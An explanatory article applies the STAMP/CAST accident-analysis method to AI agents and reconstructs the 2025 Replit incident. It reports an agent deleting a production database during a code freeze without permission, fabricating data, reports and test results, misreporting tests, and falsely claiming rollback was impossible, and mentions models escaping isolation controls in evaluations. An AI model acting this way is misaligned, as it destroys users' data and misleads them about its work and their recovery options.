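# Systemic analysis of AI agent accidents, including the 2025 Replit database deletion

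## What is an AI agent, and why study its accidents as system failures?

In July 2025, an AI coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported the deletion, the agent's written apology, and a response from Replit's chief executive.

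Systemic accident analysis is a branch of safety engineering that identifies which controls should have prevented such a loss and why they did not. Engineers developed it for aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants after software began contributing to accidents in which no component was broken. AI agents raise the same problem. The language model that writes a destructive command is one part of a product, and the other parts determine whether the command affects anything valuable.

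### The parts of an agent product

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or log in to a database, and it retains nothing between calls. An AI agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reacts to the results, usually many times per task. The software around the model, which supplies its prompt, tools, permissions, memory and checks, is called the harness. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, writes in its documentation, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

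*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the term to draft horses. The horse supplies the pull, and the harness ties it to the cart, steers it and keeps it from bolting. On de Macedo's definition, an agent's harness needs a loop of reasoning, action and observation, a set of tools, some management of the text that the model sees, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. The last condition excludes products whose only protection is instructions that the model could ignore.

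Tools are the actions that the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file or running a database command. Credentials are the passwords, keys and addresses that those tools use to log in to other systems. A database treats all commands from an account the same way, whether a person or an agent sent them, so the credential limits what an agent can do there. The environment is everything the tools can reach, such as files, servers or a live website. The user sets the task and sometimes approves single steps. The vendor sells the product, and the model developer trains the model. Anthropic does both for Claude Code, while Cursor, which sells another coding agent, runs Anthropic's models inside its own harness.

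The same model can behave very differently in two harnesses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a benchmark of 50 coding tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the open-source harness OpenCode and 12% in Cursor's. That is about one task against six, so the exact ratio means little. The paper also gives stronger evidence from safety testing. During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into third-party systems. OpenAI then built a test for this behaviour and found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and prompt of a real product instead of the research set-up. The figure applies only to that test, but it is a very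 large effect for a change that did not alter the model.

### From a sentence to a deleted table

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a customer list that is full of duplicates. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. A person or a safeguard could stop a bad command at many points between the user's request and the database.

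1. The harness joins the sentence to its standing instructions, the earlier conversation and some project files, and sends the bundle to the model. An instruction such as "never touch live data" enters here. It works only if the model follows it: Gertler and colleagues class such text as guidance, not as an enforced permission rule.
2. The model returns text that requests an action, say a command that empties the customer table so that a clean list can replace it. It could have asked a question at this point, or requested something narrower.
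3. The harness compares the request with its permission rules. Claude Code has rules that allow an action, deny it or ask the user first. A course page from the University of Virginia adds that the product also classifies commands by risk.
4. If the rule is to ask, the user sees the command and can refuse it. This check is as good as the user's grasp of the command.
5. The harness runs the command in a sandbox, a closed-off space that limits which files and network addresses the command can reach. If the database lies outside, the command fails.
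6. The database server checks the credential. An account that may read but not delete gets an error message.
7. The database deletes the rows. From now on people can only undo the command, with the help of an earlier copy.
8. The harness hands the result back to the model and the cycle starts again. The harness can still halt the run, or compare the real state of the database with the model's account of it, before a second command makes matters worse.

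The written instruction and the model's choice of command depend on the model, but the permission rule, the sandbox and the database account do not. None of these can replace another. Gertler and colleagues point out that a program inside a sound sandbox can still destroy everything in its own workspace if the permission rules allow it, and that approval rules cannot contain a program that has already escaped the sandbox. A vendor that advertises a single "security layer" therefore gives customers little information about how its product is protected.

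### Environments, backups and least privilege

Software teams usually keep at least two copies of an application. They try things out in the development environment, using test accounts and sample records, where a mistake wastes some time. Customers use the production environment, and its production database holds the live data. On Replit today, a setting called DATABASE_URL holds a different address in each environment, so the agent's sessions connect to the development database and the published application connects to the production one. Replit states that its agent cannot modify the production database. The company made this separation standard for new applications after the July 2025 deletion, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

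That restriction is an example of least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the rights its task requires. An agent that tidies a customer list in the development copy doesn't need to delete anything in production, so withholding that right causes almost no inconvenience. The rule is harder to follow when a job needs live data, such as correcting one order late at night, and people are then tempted to hand over a credential that can do everything.

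A backup is a second copy of the data, stored apart from the original. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots of the code, the project files, the conversation with the agent and the connected databases, which let a user return a whole project to an earlier point. For production data, Replit's *Data recovery* describes restoring a database to a chosen moment within the last 7 days on one plan and 28 days on others. Restoring discards any data added after that moment, including customer orders. A backup gives little protection if the credential used to delete the original can also delete the backup.

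### How a system can fail when every part works

People tend to explain accidents as chains of events, an approach that fits worn metal better than software. If moisture corrodes a tank, which then bursts and throws fragments at someone, preventing any one of these events prevents the injury. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson described a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had orders to make the computer leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm if anything in the plant went wrong. One day a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, and the computer did as specified. But catalyst had just entered the reactor and the cooling water had only begun to increase, so the water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the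 air. More reliable parts would not have helped, because no part had failed. The design lacked a rule that water must flow whenever catalyst does.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a more everyday case. A rental company on the coast of Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the device disabled them during the crossing, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

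Leveson's alternative to the chain of events is STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. In STAMP, a loss comes from inadequate control of a system, which can result from a broken part or from a bad design in which every part works. STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and CAST, Causal Analysis based on System Theory, is the method for applying them to accidents that have already happened.

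*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) uses a household thermostat as the simplest example of a controller, and the same device can illustrate the terms loss, hazard and safety constraint. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned want to avoid, such as a burst water pipe and a flooded floor in winter. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to the loss, here a room with full pipes that falls below freezing. A brief dip may do no harm, but a long frost will burst the pipes. The owner cannot control the frost but can control the heating, which is why safety engineers focus on the hazard. The safety constraint is the requirement that rules out the hazard, in this case that rooms with pipes must stay above freezing.

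The thermostat is the controller, meant to enforce that constraint. It sends commands to the heater and receives feedback from a sensor. Its process model, a term unrelated to language models, is its internal representation of what it controls. For a thermostat, this is just a stored temperature, the dial setting and a rule or two about how heating changes the reading.

If the sensor is in a living room with a log fire, it can correctly report 22 degrees and the thermostat can correctly leave the heater off while the pipes in the kitchen freeze. The process model has one temperature for the whole house, which is wrong for the kitchen. In STAMP, the missing heat is an unsafe control action, which means that a controller creates a hazard by giving a command, withholding it, mistiming it or applying it for the wrong duration. Inadequate feedback has also led to real accidents. At the Three Mile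 Island nuclear plant, Leveson writes, operators saw a signal that a valve had moved as commanded, but the wiring could only show that the valve had received power.

Controllers also have controllers. Someone chose where to put the sensor, and a building code may have applied to that choice. Leveson calls this arrangement a control structure, in which commands and rules pass down and feedback passes up.

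For an agent with access to a database, the loss might be destroyed customer data, and the hazard might be a state in which the agent can erase live data without a check. The controllers include the permission rules, the database account, the user, the vendor's engineers and managers, and eventually regulators and courts. The agent is also a controller, and its process model can be wrong, as the thermostat's was. If the text given to the model describes a connection as the development database but the address leads to production, a deletion that is sensible given that text will destroy live data, and a more obedient model would issue the same command.

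Leveson distinguishes controls that protect by being present from controls that must detect something and respond in time. In her example, a high-power outlet sits behind a door. If the circuit runs through the door, opening the door cuts the power. The other design uses a sensor on the door that signals a controller to cut the power, and either part can fail. A credential without permission to delete resembles the first design. An approval prompt is closer to the second, because the user has to read the command, understand it and refuse it before it runs.

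Research on AI agents has been moving in the same direction. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. *HarnessRisk* (2026), another benchmark, tests models and harnesses only together.

### Who is at fault, and why the controls did not hold

An investigator can try to find out who is at fault, or why the controls did not prevent the loss. These inquiries stop at different causes. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia after a pilot typed R into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. R selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for why the keystroke led to the turn. One is that the pilot hurried and did not check. Others are that the printed chart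 marked Rozo with an R while the computer required the full name, that the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate beacon names, and that no worldwide standard governed navigation databases. Each explanation accounts for the events. An airline that stops at the pilot's haste will tell its pilots to be careful, but they will keep using the same chart.

An investigation can stop just as conveniently at an AI agent, especially if it has written an apology, or at the user who trusted it. Leveson calls blame "the enemy of safety", partly because people who fear it speak less openly to investigators. Her claim is about how to learn from accidents and does not excuse anyone. She treats blame as a legal and moral matter with its own purposes, such as deciding who pays.

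*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to AI. It contrasts a "person approach", which attributes an error to the individual, with a "system approach", which examines the surroundings. It insists that the system approach does not neglect the individual, and it includes retraining the model among its remedies. The companies remain accountable too. If an agent held a credential it did not need, somebody issued that credential, and somebody else decided that the product was fit to sell. An inquiry into the controls may well hold more people accountable than a search for the culprit would.

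## How does a CAST analysis work?

Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) sets out an order in which investigators can examine the controls to learn why they did not hold. Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)* condenses the handbook into five steps.

| Step | What goes in | What the investigator asks | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble basic information | Records, interviews, the damaged system | What did people lose, what state was the system in, and what happened in what order? | Losses, hazards, safety constraints, a timeline without blame, open questions |
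| Model the control structure | The hazards and constraints, and knowledge of who ran and supervised the system | Who or what had the job of enforcing each constraint, with which commands and what feedback? | A diagram of the controllers |
| Analyse each controller | The diagram and the timeline | What was its responsibility, what did it do, what did it take to be true, and why did that seem reasonable? | An explanation of each controller's part in the loss |
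| Identify flaws in the structure as a whole | The explanations for all controllers | What affected several controllers at once? | System-wide factors |
| Create an improvement programme | Every flaw found so far | Which changes would strengthen the controls, who will make them, and how will anyone know that they work? | Recommendations with owners, budgets and checks |

Leveson's analysis of a chemical explosion in the Netherlands shows what each step adds. Her *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* reworked the official Dutch investigation for a European Union exercise on accident-analysis methods in 2016 and 2017. She returned to the case in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), her latest restatement of the approach.

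### Assembling the basic information

In June 2014 Shell was restarting a unit at its Moerdijk plant after replacing the catalyst, a bed of pellets that speeds up a reaction. Operators warmed the unit by circulating a liquid, ethylbenzene, over the pellets. The flows of liquid and nitrogen were too low to wet all the pellets, and in the dry patches the pellets reacted with the ethylbenzene, heated up and released gas. An automatic device designed to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, then closed the gas outlet as intended. This trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. The pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people working nearby.

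The investigator first names the losses and hazards, then turns each hazard into a constraint. At Moerdijk, one hazard was an uncontrolled release of energy, so one constraint was that the plant must keep its chemicals under control at all times. The investigator then sets out a timeline. Leveson puts questions beside the events instead of conclusions. For the closing of the gas outlet, she asks whether the operators noticed it, and whether the designers had recognised that a device for keeping liquid out of the flare could also keep gas in. If the designers had, she asks why neither the design nor the operating procedures dealt with it.

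This step also covers the equipment. Leveson found that no physical control failed before the vessels burst, but the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots, and the pressure relief devices could not handle such a fast rise in pressure.

The open questions keep an inquiry from stopping at the first convenient cause. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, a software engineer's digest of the handbook, gives an example from a software company. After an outage of almost two hours, support staff told the customer that the root cause was someone switching on a setting while an incompatible one was active, and they promised to block the combination. The blogger asked why the product had allowed it, whether engineers routinely changed such settings without consulting anyone, and why the company learned of the outage from the customer's phone call.

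### Drawing the control structure

The investigator then draws a diagram of the controllers as they were at the time of the loss. Leveson's diagram for Moerdijk has the chemical process at the bottom, with the automated process control system and the operators directly above it. Plant operations, safety management and executive management are higher up, and the parent company, Dutch regulators and the European Union are above them. The diagram also includes the Shell division that designed the unit and the catalyst supplier, although neither was running the plant that night.

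The diagram should record each controller's responsibilities, the commands it can give and the feedback it receives. Leveson ties these to the ordinary management ideas of responsibility, authority and accountability. A manager who has to keep a process safe but cannot stop it has responsibility without authority, and the diagram shows this before anyone has examined the manager's conduct. Besides devices and orders, Henderson's summary counts training, maintenance, incentives, insurance and regulation as controls.

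Leveson did not have Shell's internal organisation chart, so she inferred parts of the structure from the official report, Shell's website and her knowledge of the industry. She argues that errors in the inferred structure matter little, because somebody should hold each responsibility however the company is organised. Her argument is fair when the aim is to find jobs that nobody did, but weaker when a reader wants to know whether the company had assigned them.

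### Questioning each controller

The analysis starts with the controllers closest to the damage and moves up. For each one, the investigator answers four questions, shown here for the Moerdijk operators.

1. What was the controller's responsibility for preventing the loss? Management seems to have relied on the operators to notice anything strange and stop the restart.
2. What did it do, or fail to do, that created the hazard? The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, which is an unsafe command. They also left the manual trip switches alone, which is a necessary command withheld.
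3. What did its process model contain? The operators thought that the reactor was warming too slowly and that alarms and pressure swings were normal during a restart. Like the designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, so a runaway reaction seemed impossible.
4. What in the context made the action seem reasonable? Nobody had trained the operators in starting up the plant. Their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and the process control system, which Shell had configured for normal running, gave them little or no help.

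The context that explains one controller's behavior usually leads the analysis to the controller above it. The work instructions for the restart did not list the nitrogen flow as a critical value. Operators without the necessary experience had written those instructions, and no safety expert had reviewed them, so the analysis turns next to operations management. Someone had also decided not to give the control system an emergency stop for restarts, but the Dutch Safety Board's report gives no reason for this. At the top of the control structure, regulators with limited resources mostly checked that Shell had the right documents, with a few spot checks on whether staff followed them.

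These answers have gaps partly because Leveson was working from a finished report and could not interview the designers or managers. According to a 2018 summary from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, her analysis raised many questions that the official report left unanswered, including some about Shell's safety culture. Anyone who applies CAST to public records alone will have the same problem, and an honest analysis will list the questions it can't answer and leave them open.

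### How the wording guards against hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it has happened. Investigators are at risk of it because they know how the night ended, which the operators did not. Leveson treats "could have" and "should have" as signs of this bias. "The operators should have responded to the alarms" may be true, but it leaves Shell with nothing to change except the operators. An investigator who asks what the operators took the alarms to mean learns that restarts set off alarms so regularly that people had stopped treating them as warnings. This finding is more useful because engineers can act on it.

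Leveson objects on similar grounds to saying that a person or a program "failed", because the word expresses disapproval without explaining anything. The term "unsafe control action" instead describes a command and the circumstances in which it was given. Operators are supposed to add heat during a restart, and doing so became dangerous only because the reactor was already too hot.

The questions are based on the premise that, apart from a few exceptional individuals, nobody does something believing it will cause an accident. This premise suits most industrial accidents but would suit sabotage badly. It could also make an investigator too generous, since almost any decision looks sensible given enough context. Leveson claims only that CAST is an attempt to remove as much hindsight bias as possible.

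### Looking across the whole structure

Some causes do not belong to any single controller. The handbook's list, in Henderson's summary, covers:

- communication and coordination between controllers
- the safety information system, through which an organisation stores and shares what it knows about hazards
- the design of the safety management system
- safety culture, the values and assumptions behind safety decisions
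- economic pressure
- the wider environment of the system
- change over time, including a slow drift towards higher risk

A change over time helped cause the explosion at Moerdijk. When Shell adopted the process, tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the tests. The changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions prevented an explosion. Leveson asks whether information about those incidents entered Shell's safety information system and, if it did, whether the people who analysed hazards at Moerdijk looked for it or thought it irrelevant to their plant.

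A list of that night's events would begin with a maintenance stop and a change of pellets that went smoothly. It would leave out the missing test, because nobody ran that test over a period of years and the omission did not happen at a particular time. Yet the omission explains why the operators, designers and safety analysts all held the same false belief, and why better training based on that belief would not have helped.

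In her 2026 paper, Leveson sorts causes into three levels. The lowest contains the events, such as the explosion. The middle level contains the conditions that directly produced them, such as a poor valve design or an operator who did not respond to a signal. The top level contains systemic factors, such as weak control over changes, production pressure or overconfidence. Events are usually peculiar to one accident, while systemic factors recur across a company or an industry, so she expects correcting them to bring the widest benefit. She defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, whereas most engineers usually combine the probability of a failure with its severity. By her definition, the risk at Moerdijk rose when the catalyst changed without a test, long before anything leaked.

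### From findings to an improvement programme

The last step produces recommendations. Each recommended change needs an owner, a priority, a schedule and a budget, and the organisation has to collect feedback on whether the change strengthened the control. Many recommendations concern missing feedback. For Moerdijk, Leveson suggests a leading indicator, a regular check on an assumption that the safety of the design depends on. If Shell had checked for changes in the catalyst, it could have discovered that its old test results no longer applied.

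CAST tends to produce many recommendations. The research group MIT PSAS lists a 2024 analysis of a medical accident involving laboratory data, in which Harrington and colleagues made dozens of recommendations beyond the changes that followed the original investigation. These recommendations addressed communication between departments, economic pressure and weak regulation. A long list can also be a burden, and some papers, including *A hybrid STAMP-fuzzy DEMATEL-ISM approach for analyzing the factors influencing building collapse*, criticize STAMP for the time and expertise it requires.

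### CAST applied to an AI system

The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has applied CAST to AI. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) began with 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms. According to an earlier version by Walsh, Schulker and Davison (2025), the US Department of Defense funded the work.

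The 100 incidents involved 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property. These came mainly from AI systems that move, and the usual hazard was a machine not keeping a minimum distance from something else. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits came mostly from systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. Walsh and Schulker conclude that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, though the unsafe control actions and their remedies may be. Incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and submitted, so the counts don't reliably show how often each kind of accident happens.

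They then applied all five steps to one case. A health system ran a programme with limited places that gave extra care to high-risk patients. A machine-learning model gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th went to a doctor for evaluation. A later study found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that other Black patients who needed the care were not getting it.

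The engineers had trained the model to predict future costs from past insurance claims, as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less medical care than they need, so their claims were low and their scores were too. The model was doing what its training had prepared it to do. When Walsh and Schulker examined the controllers, they found these reasons:

| Controller | Role in the loss | Why |
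|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Chose claims as the measure of need | Limited knowledge of the medical and social context, no better measure available, no feedback from use |
| Administrators | Approved the model | Could not see how it worked, no feedback from use |
| Model | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | Predicted claims instead of need |
| Doctors | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | Trusted the model, and had a similar bias |

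Walsh and Schulker then looked at the structure as a whole. They found that the model had a lot of authority, that nobody received information on how its decisions turned out, and that the doctors and administrators had social and medical knowledge that never reached the engineers. They recommend training the model on another measure, such as the number of active chronic conditions, involving medical experts and a diverse panel in the design, and publishing anonymised results. They also suggest giving the model a smaller role, such as advising doctors, but warn that this works only if the doctors do not have the same bias.

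The case is a limited precedent for accidents with AI agents. The hospital model scored patients but did not work through a task using tools. The control structure stops at the health system's own administrators and engineers, leaving out the regulators and insurers that Leveson would normally include. Walsh and Schulker demonstrated the method but did not test whether their recommendations reduced the harm.

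### CAST and its forward-looking sister

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the same accident model before anything has gone wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. Analysts define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, work out how each control action could become unsafe, and then look for all the loss scenarios that could explain how each unsafe action might come about. CAST reconstructs only the scenario that occurred. In 2026 Leveson cited a comparison at a fertiliser plant in which STPA anticipated causes of a real fire that an established method had missed, but that is evidence for STPA, not for CAST.

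If a company carried out an STPA before an accident, its list of scenarios should include the accident. The scenario may be missing because the analysts overlooked it or because the system changed after they finished. If the scenario is on the list, the company knew of the danger but did not put an effective control in place. Henderson describes all three as breaks between the analysis and the working system. An investigator would examine the quality of the analysis in the first case, the company's handling of changes in the second, and the managers' decisions about a known risk in the third.

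Because CAST and STPA use the same kind of control structure, Mylius proposes that investigators at AI companies could start a CAST inquiry quickly from an existing STPA model and its list of unsafe control actions. During an incident, staff could use the same material to find the unsafe action and stop the harm from spreading. The proposal is plausible, but Mylius does not test it on a real accident. It would save the most work where the existing control structure diagram still matches the product. If a vendor has since given its agent a new tool or a more powerful credential, it would have to redraw the diagram first. Otherwise, investigators would begin with the same outdated assumptions as the people who designed the controls.

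## What happened in the Replit database deletion?

A CAST inquiry begins with the losses and a timeline. Most of the timeline for the Replit deletion comes from the customer, Jason Lemkin, who posted about his project on X almost daily and attached screenshots of his conversations with the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in his own post.

Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. He is not a professional programmer. Replit's product let him create an app by describing it in ordinary language, a practice called vibe coding.

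### The week before the deletion

Lemkin built a first prototype in a few hours, as he wrote in SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future*, then started a second project that he wanted to bring to commercial grade. After two and a half days and $200 in fees, he thought it was 5% to 10% complete. It was a web app for browsing a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company interview with Masad quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

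*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) reconstructs the project day by day from Lemkin's posts and dates its start to 10 July 2025. Problems began on 13 July, when the app stopped working, the same bugs kept coming back, and the agent added invented people to the database. The agent also overwrote the app's database "without asking", which Lemkin described publicly several days before the deletion. *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* (Gil) adds that the agent produced fake reports and a parallel, fake algorithm that made the app appear to work.

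Lemkin found more invented data on 14 July. The next day he began isolating each day's changes to protect his finished work. On 16 July the agent wrote that its test results came from hardcoded data, values written into the program in place of the real ones. It described its own conduct as "lazy and deceptive".

TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* counts 17 July as the eighth day of the project. Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the whole day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a unit test, an automatic check on one small piece of a program. He had the agent write an apology, which went to Replit's team. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, quotes him as saying the letter was full of half-truths. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code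 freeze* places the letter on the eighth day, before Lemkin discovered the deletion, so it probably concerned the fake data.

### The freeze and the deletion

As far as the public record shows, the freeze consisted of written instructions, with no technical lock to enforce them. Lemkin's project had a file of standing directions for the agent, replit.md. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the file told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. The agent's later messages quote a directive that begins "NO MORE CHANGES" and mention several separate freeze instructions.

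Accounts of when the deletion happened differ by a day, and nobody has published the hour. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's "Day 9" post under the date of 18 July. In the post, Lemkin says that he and the agent had improved the core pages by the end of "yesterday", and that the agent then deleted the production database. That points to 17 July or the following night. Gil puts the deletion on day 8, Athrappully puts it on day 9, and Rebholz says Lemkin was working past midnight. Runtime's *The other side of the AI coding boom* dates the posts about it to Thursday evening, which was 17 July. Part of the disagreement may arise because X can show the same post under different dates in different time zones.

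Lemkin seems to have found the damage when he came back to the project. The Fast Company interview describes it that way, and this account is consistent with a post in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), in which he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session.

heise online quotes a screenshot in which the agent said it had run the command "npm run db:push" without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. "npm run" starts a script defined in the project's own files. Scripts named db:push usually change a database's tables to match the design in the code, and data can be lost if the two don't match. Console & PC Gaming reports that the agent also said it had dropped the production tables and replaced them with empty ones. That would be consistent with such a script,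 but nobody has published the script itself.

In this explanation, the database already looked empty to the agent before it ran the command that supposedly emptied it. It may have looked empty because a query failed or went to the wrong place, or because an earlier action had removed the records. Press accounts mostly treat the command as the cause of the deletion, and they may be right, but the published screenshots do not show whether it was.

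When Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, it answered yes. It listed the instructions it had broken and, at his request, rated the severity 95 out of 100. It also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although the project was about nine days old.

### The recovery and Replit's reply

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. It said that rollback did not cover databases, that the agent had destroyed all earlier versions, and that no automatic backups existed. But Replit's quick-start guide, as quoted by The Stack, described rollback as a feature that also reverts database changes.

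Lemkin believed the agent at first, but then he tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. 80 Level's *AI coding tool deletes months of work for developer* puts the recovery on the day after the deletion. LatestLY shows his post about it dated 18 July and The Register dates it to 19 July, so the records were probably missing for no more than two days. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. In a retrospective on SaaStr, he wrote that the claim had nearly prevented the recovery.

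Accounts also differ on who restored the data. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, while Fast Company credited Replit. Both probably describe the same event, in which Lemkin used Replit's rollback feature.

Lemkin resumed work on 19 July. On 20 July he tried to impose another code freeze and wrote that the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database. The Register reported both complaints but no second loss of data.

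Masad replied on X on Sunday 20 July, though Runtime dates the reply to Saturday and Gil dates it to Monday. He wrote that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible". He said that Replit had backups, that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, and that he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning. He promised a refund, a post-mortem and several product changes, including separate databases for development and production. Lemkin answered, "Mega improvements - love it!" Replit launched the separate databases in beta on Monday. Lemkin had written that he would never trust Replit again, but by 22 July he was back on the platform.

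### Who vouches for what

| Basis | Claims that rest on it |
|---|---|
| Lemkin's reports, partly with screenshots | Invented people, reports and test results from 13 July; an earlier overwrite of the database; the freeze instructions; the successful rollback; the second broken freeze |
| Replit's confirmation | The agent deleted production data while working in development; backups existed; the agent lacked the relevant documentation |
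| The agent's statements alone | The name of the command; the empty-looking database as the trigger; the "panic"; the severity score |

The deletion itself is well supported, since the customer and the vendor agree on it and the vendor had no reason to invent it. The agent's explanation, in the third row, is much weaker evidence because a language model can produce a plausible account of its own conduct without reliable access to what caused it. In his published reply, Masad did not endorse that explanation or mention the number of records, the wording of the freeze or the invented data.

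Accounts differ on whether developers could keep separate development and production databases on Replit. Lemkin wrote in his retrospective that he never imagined the preview and production versions of his app shared one database. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) that developers could always separate the two, but had to do so manually. Runtime understood Masad to have acknowledged that Replit had no way to separate them. According to Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters*, a machine-made digest of news coverage, Replit said in its announcement that its apps had used a single database for development and live data. These statements are compatible if one database was the default and an experienced developer could have added a second, but nobody has published the settings of Lemkin's project.

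### The figures

The deleted database held records on 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. Tom's Hardware attributes both counts to the agent's itemised account of the deletion. Lemkin repeated them in his retrospective after recovering the data, which lends them some support, but he did not say he had counted the records himself.

Lemkin said in a LinkedIn video that he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but it is unclear what he warned it against. The Register places the remark next to his complaint that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) connects it to instructions not to change any code, and Lemkin's retrospective connects it to the freeze. Without a transcript, the figure can't be taken as the number of times he told the agent to leave the production database alone.

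Accounts of how long Lemkin worked also differ. He said he spent 80 hours vibe coding in one week in the video and more than 100 hours over nine days in the retrospective, and both can be true. heise online reports that he lost about 100 hours because of the deletion, but in the retrospective those are the hours he had worked before it.

### What the press mixed up

Several outlets reported that the agent had deleted a codebase, meaning the program rather than the data. Gil's article and The Cyber Express both use the word in their headlines, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* says the tool deleted a company's "entire codebase". Lemkin and Masad, however, both wrote about a database. None of the detailed accounts describes any loss of code, and Lemkin carried on with the project two days later.

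The 4,000 fictional people are separate from the roughly 2,400 real records. Lemkin had been reporting invented people since 13 July, well before the deletion. Some accounts nevertheless describe the fabrication as an attempt to hide the deletion, including OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor. No source gives a date for the 4,000 fictional records, so some of them could have been created afterwards.

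The same OECD entry refers to "permanent data loss", and Console & PC Gaming wrote that the data was "gone for good". Athrappully's article of 23 July says Lemkin was unable to roll back, although he had done so days earlier. These accounts repeat the agent's false claim as fact.

Headlines about a "company database" may also exaggerate what was at stake. The records belonged to the app Lemkin was building, and nothing suggests that SaaStr's other systems lost anything. According to heise online, he told his followers that the data was real but the app was a demo. The Stack considered "production" a rather grand term for a quickly made pet project, and Runtime reported that no actual user data was harmed. In his retrospective, Lemkin treated the incident as more serious and referred to "live business data". The public record does not show how many people, if any, relied on the app besides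 Lemkin.

### What nobody has published

Masad promised a post-mortem that would "determine exactly what happened". Replit does not appear to have published one, though it may have completed one for internal use. Its blog post about separating the databases and Masad's interview with Fast Company are not technical accounts of the session.

The missing evidence includes:

- The model and its version. The Stack reported a combination of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from Anthropic. heise online reported that Lemkin was apparently using Sonnet 4 in place of Opus 4 by then, for reasons of cost and performance. Replit's public statements name neither.
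- The system prompt, meaning Replit's own standing instructions to the model, and whatever else the harness sent to the model just before the command.
- Lemkin's exact prompts and the full conversation. The Stack noted that he never posted them, so readers have only the screenshots he chose.
- The exact commands, including the contents of the db:push script and anything the agent ran before it.
- The logs of the harness and the database server, which could show when the records disappeared and which command removed them.
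- The time of the snapshot that Lemkin restored, and whether he lost any records that he had added after it.

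## Which controls were missing in the Replit case?

No one appears to have published a full CAST analysis of the Replit deletion. The analysis below is a reconstruction based on Lemkin's posts, Replit's public statements and documentation, and press reports. It uses no interviews or internal logs, so several findings about Replit's decisions are inferences. These are marked in the table at the end of the level-by-level analysis.

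### Losses, hazards and constraints

Lemkin could not use his records for up to two days, lost some working time and, for a while, stopped trusting the product. Replit's reputation suffered somewhat, and the company promised a refund. The losses stayed small because the app was not yet in commercial use. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) quotes a later post in which Lemkin wrote that the deletion "might have been much worse" if it had been. He expected to reach that stage two to four weeks later.

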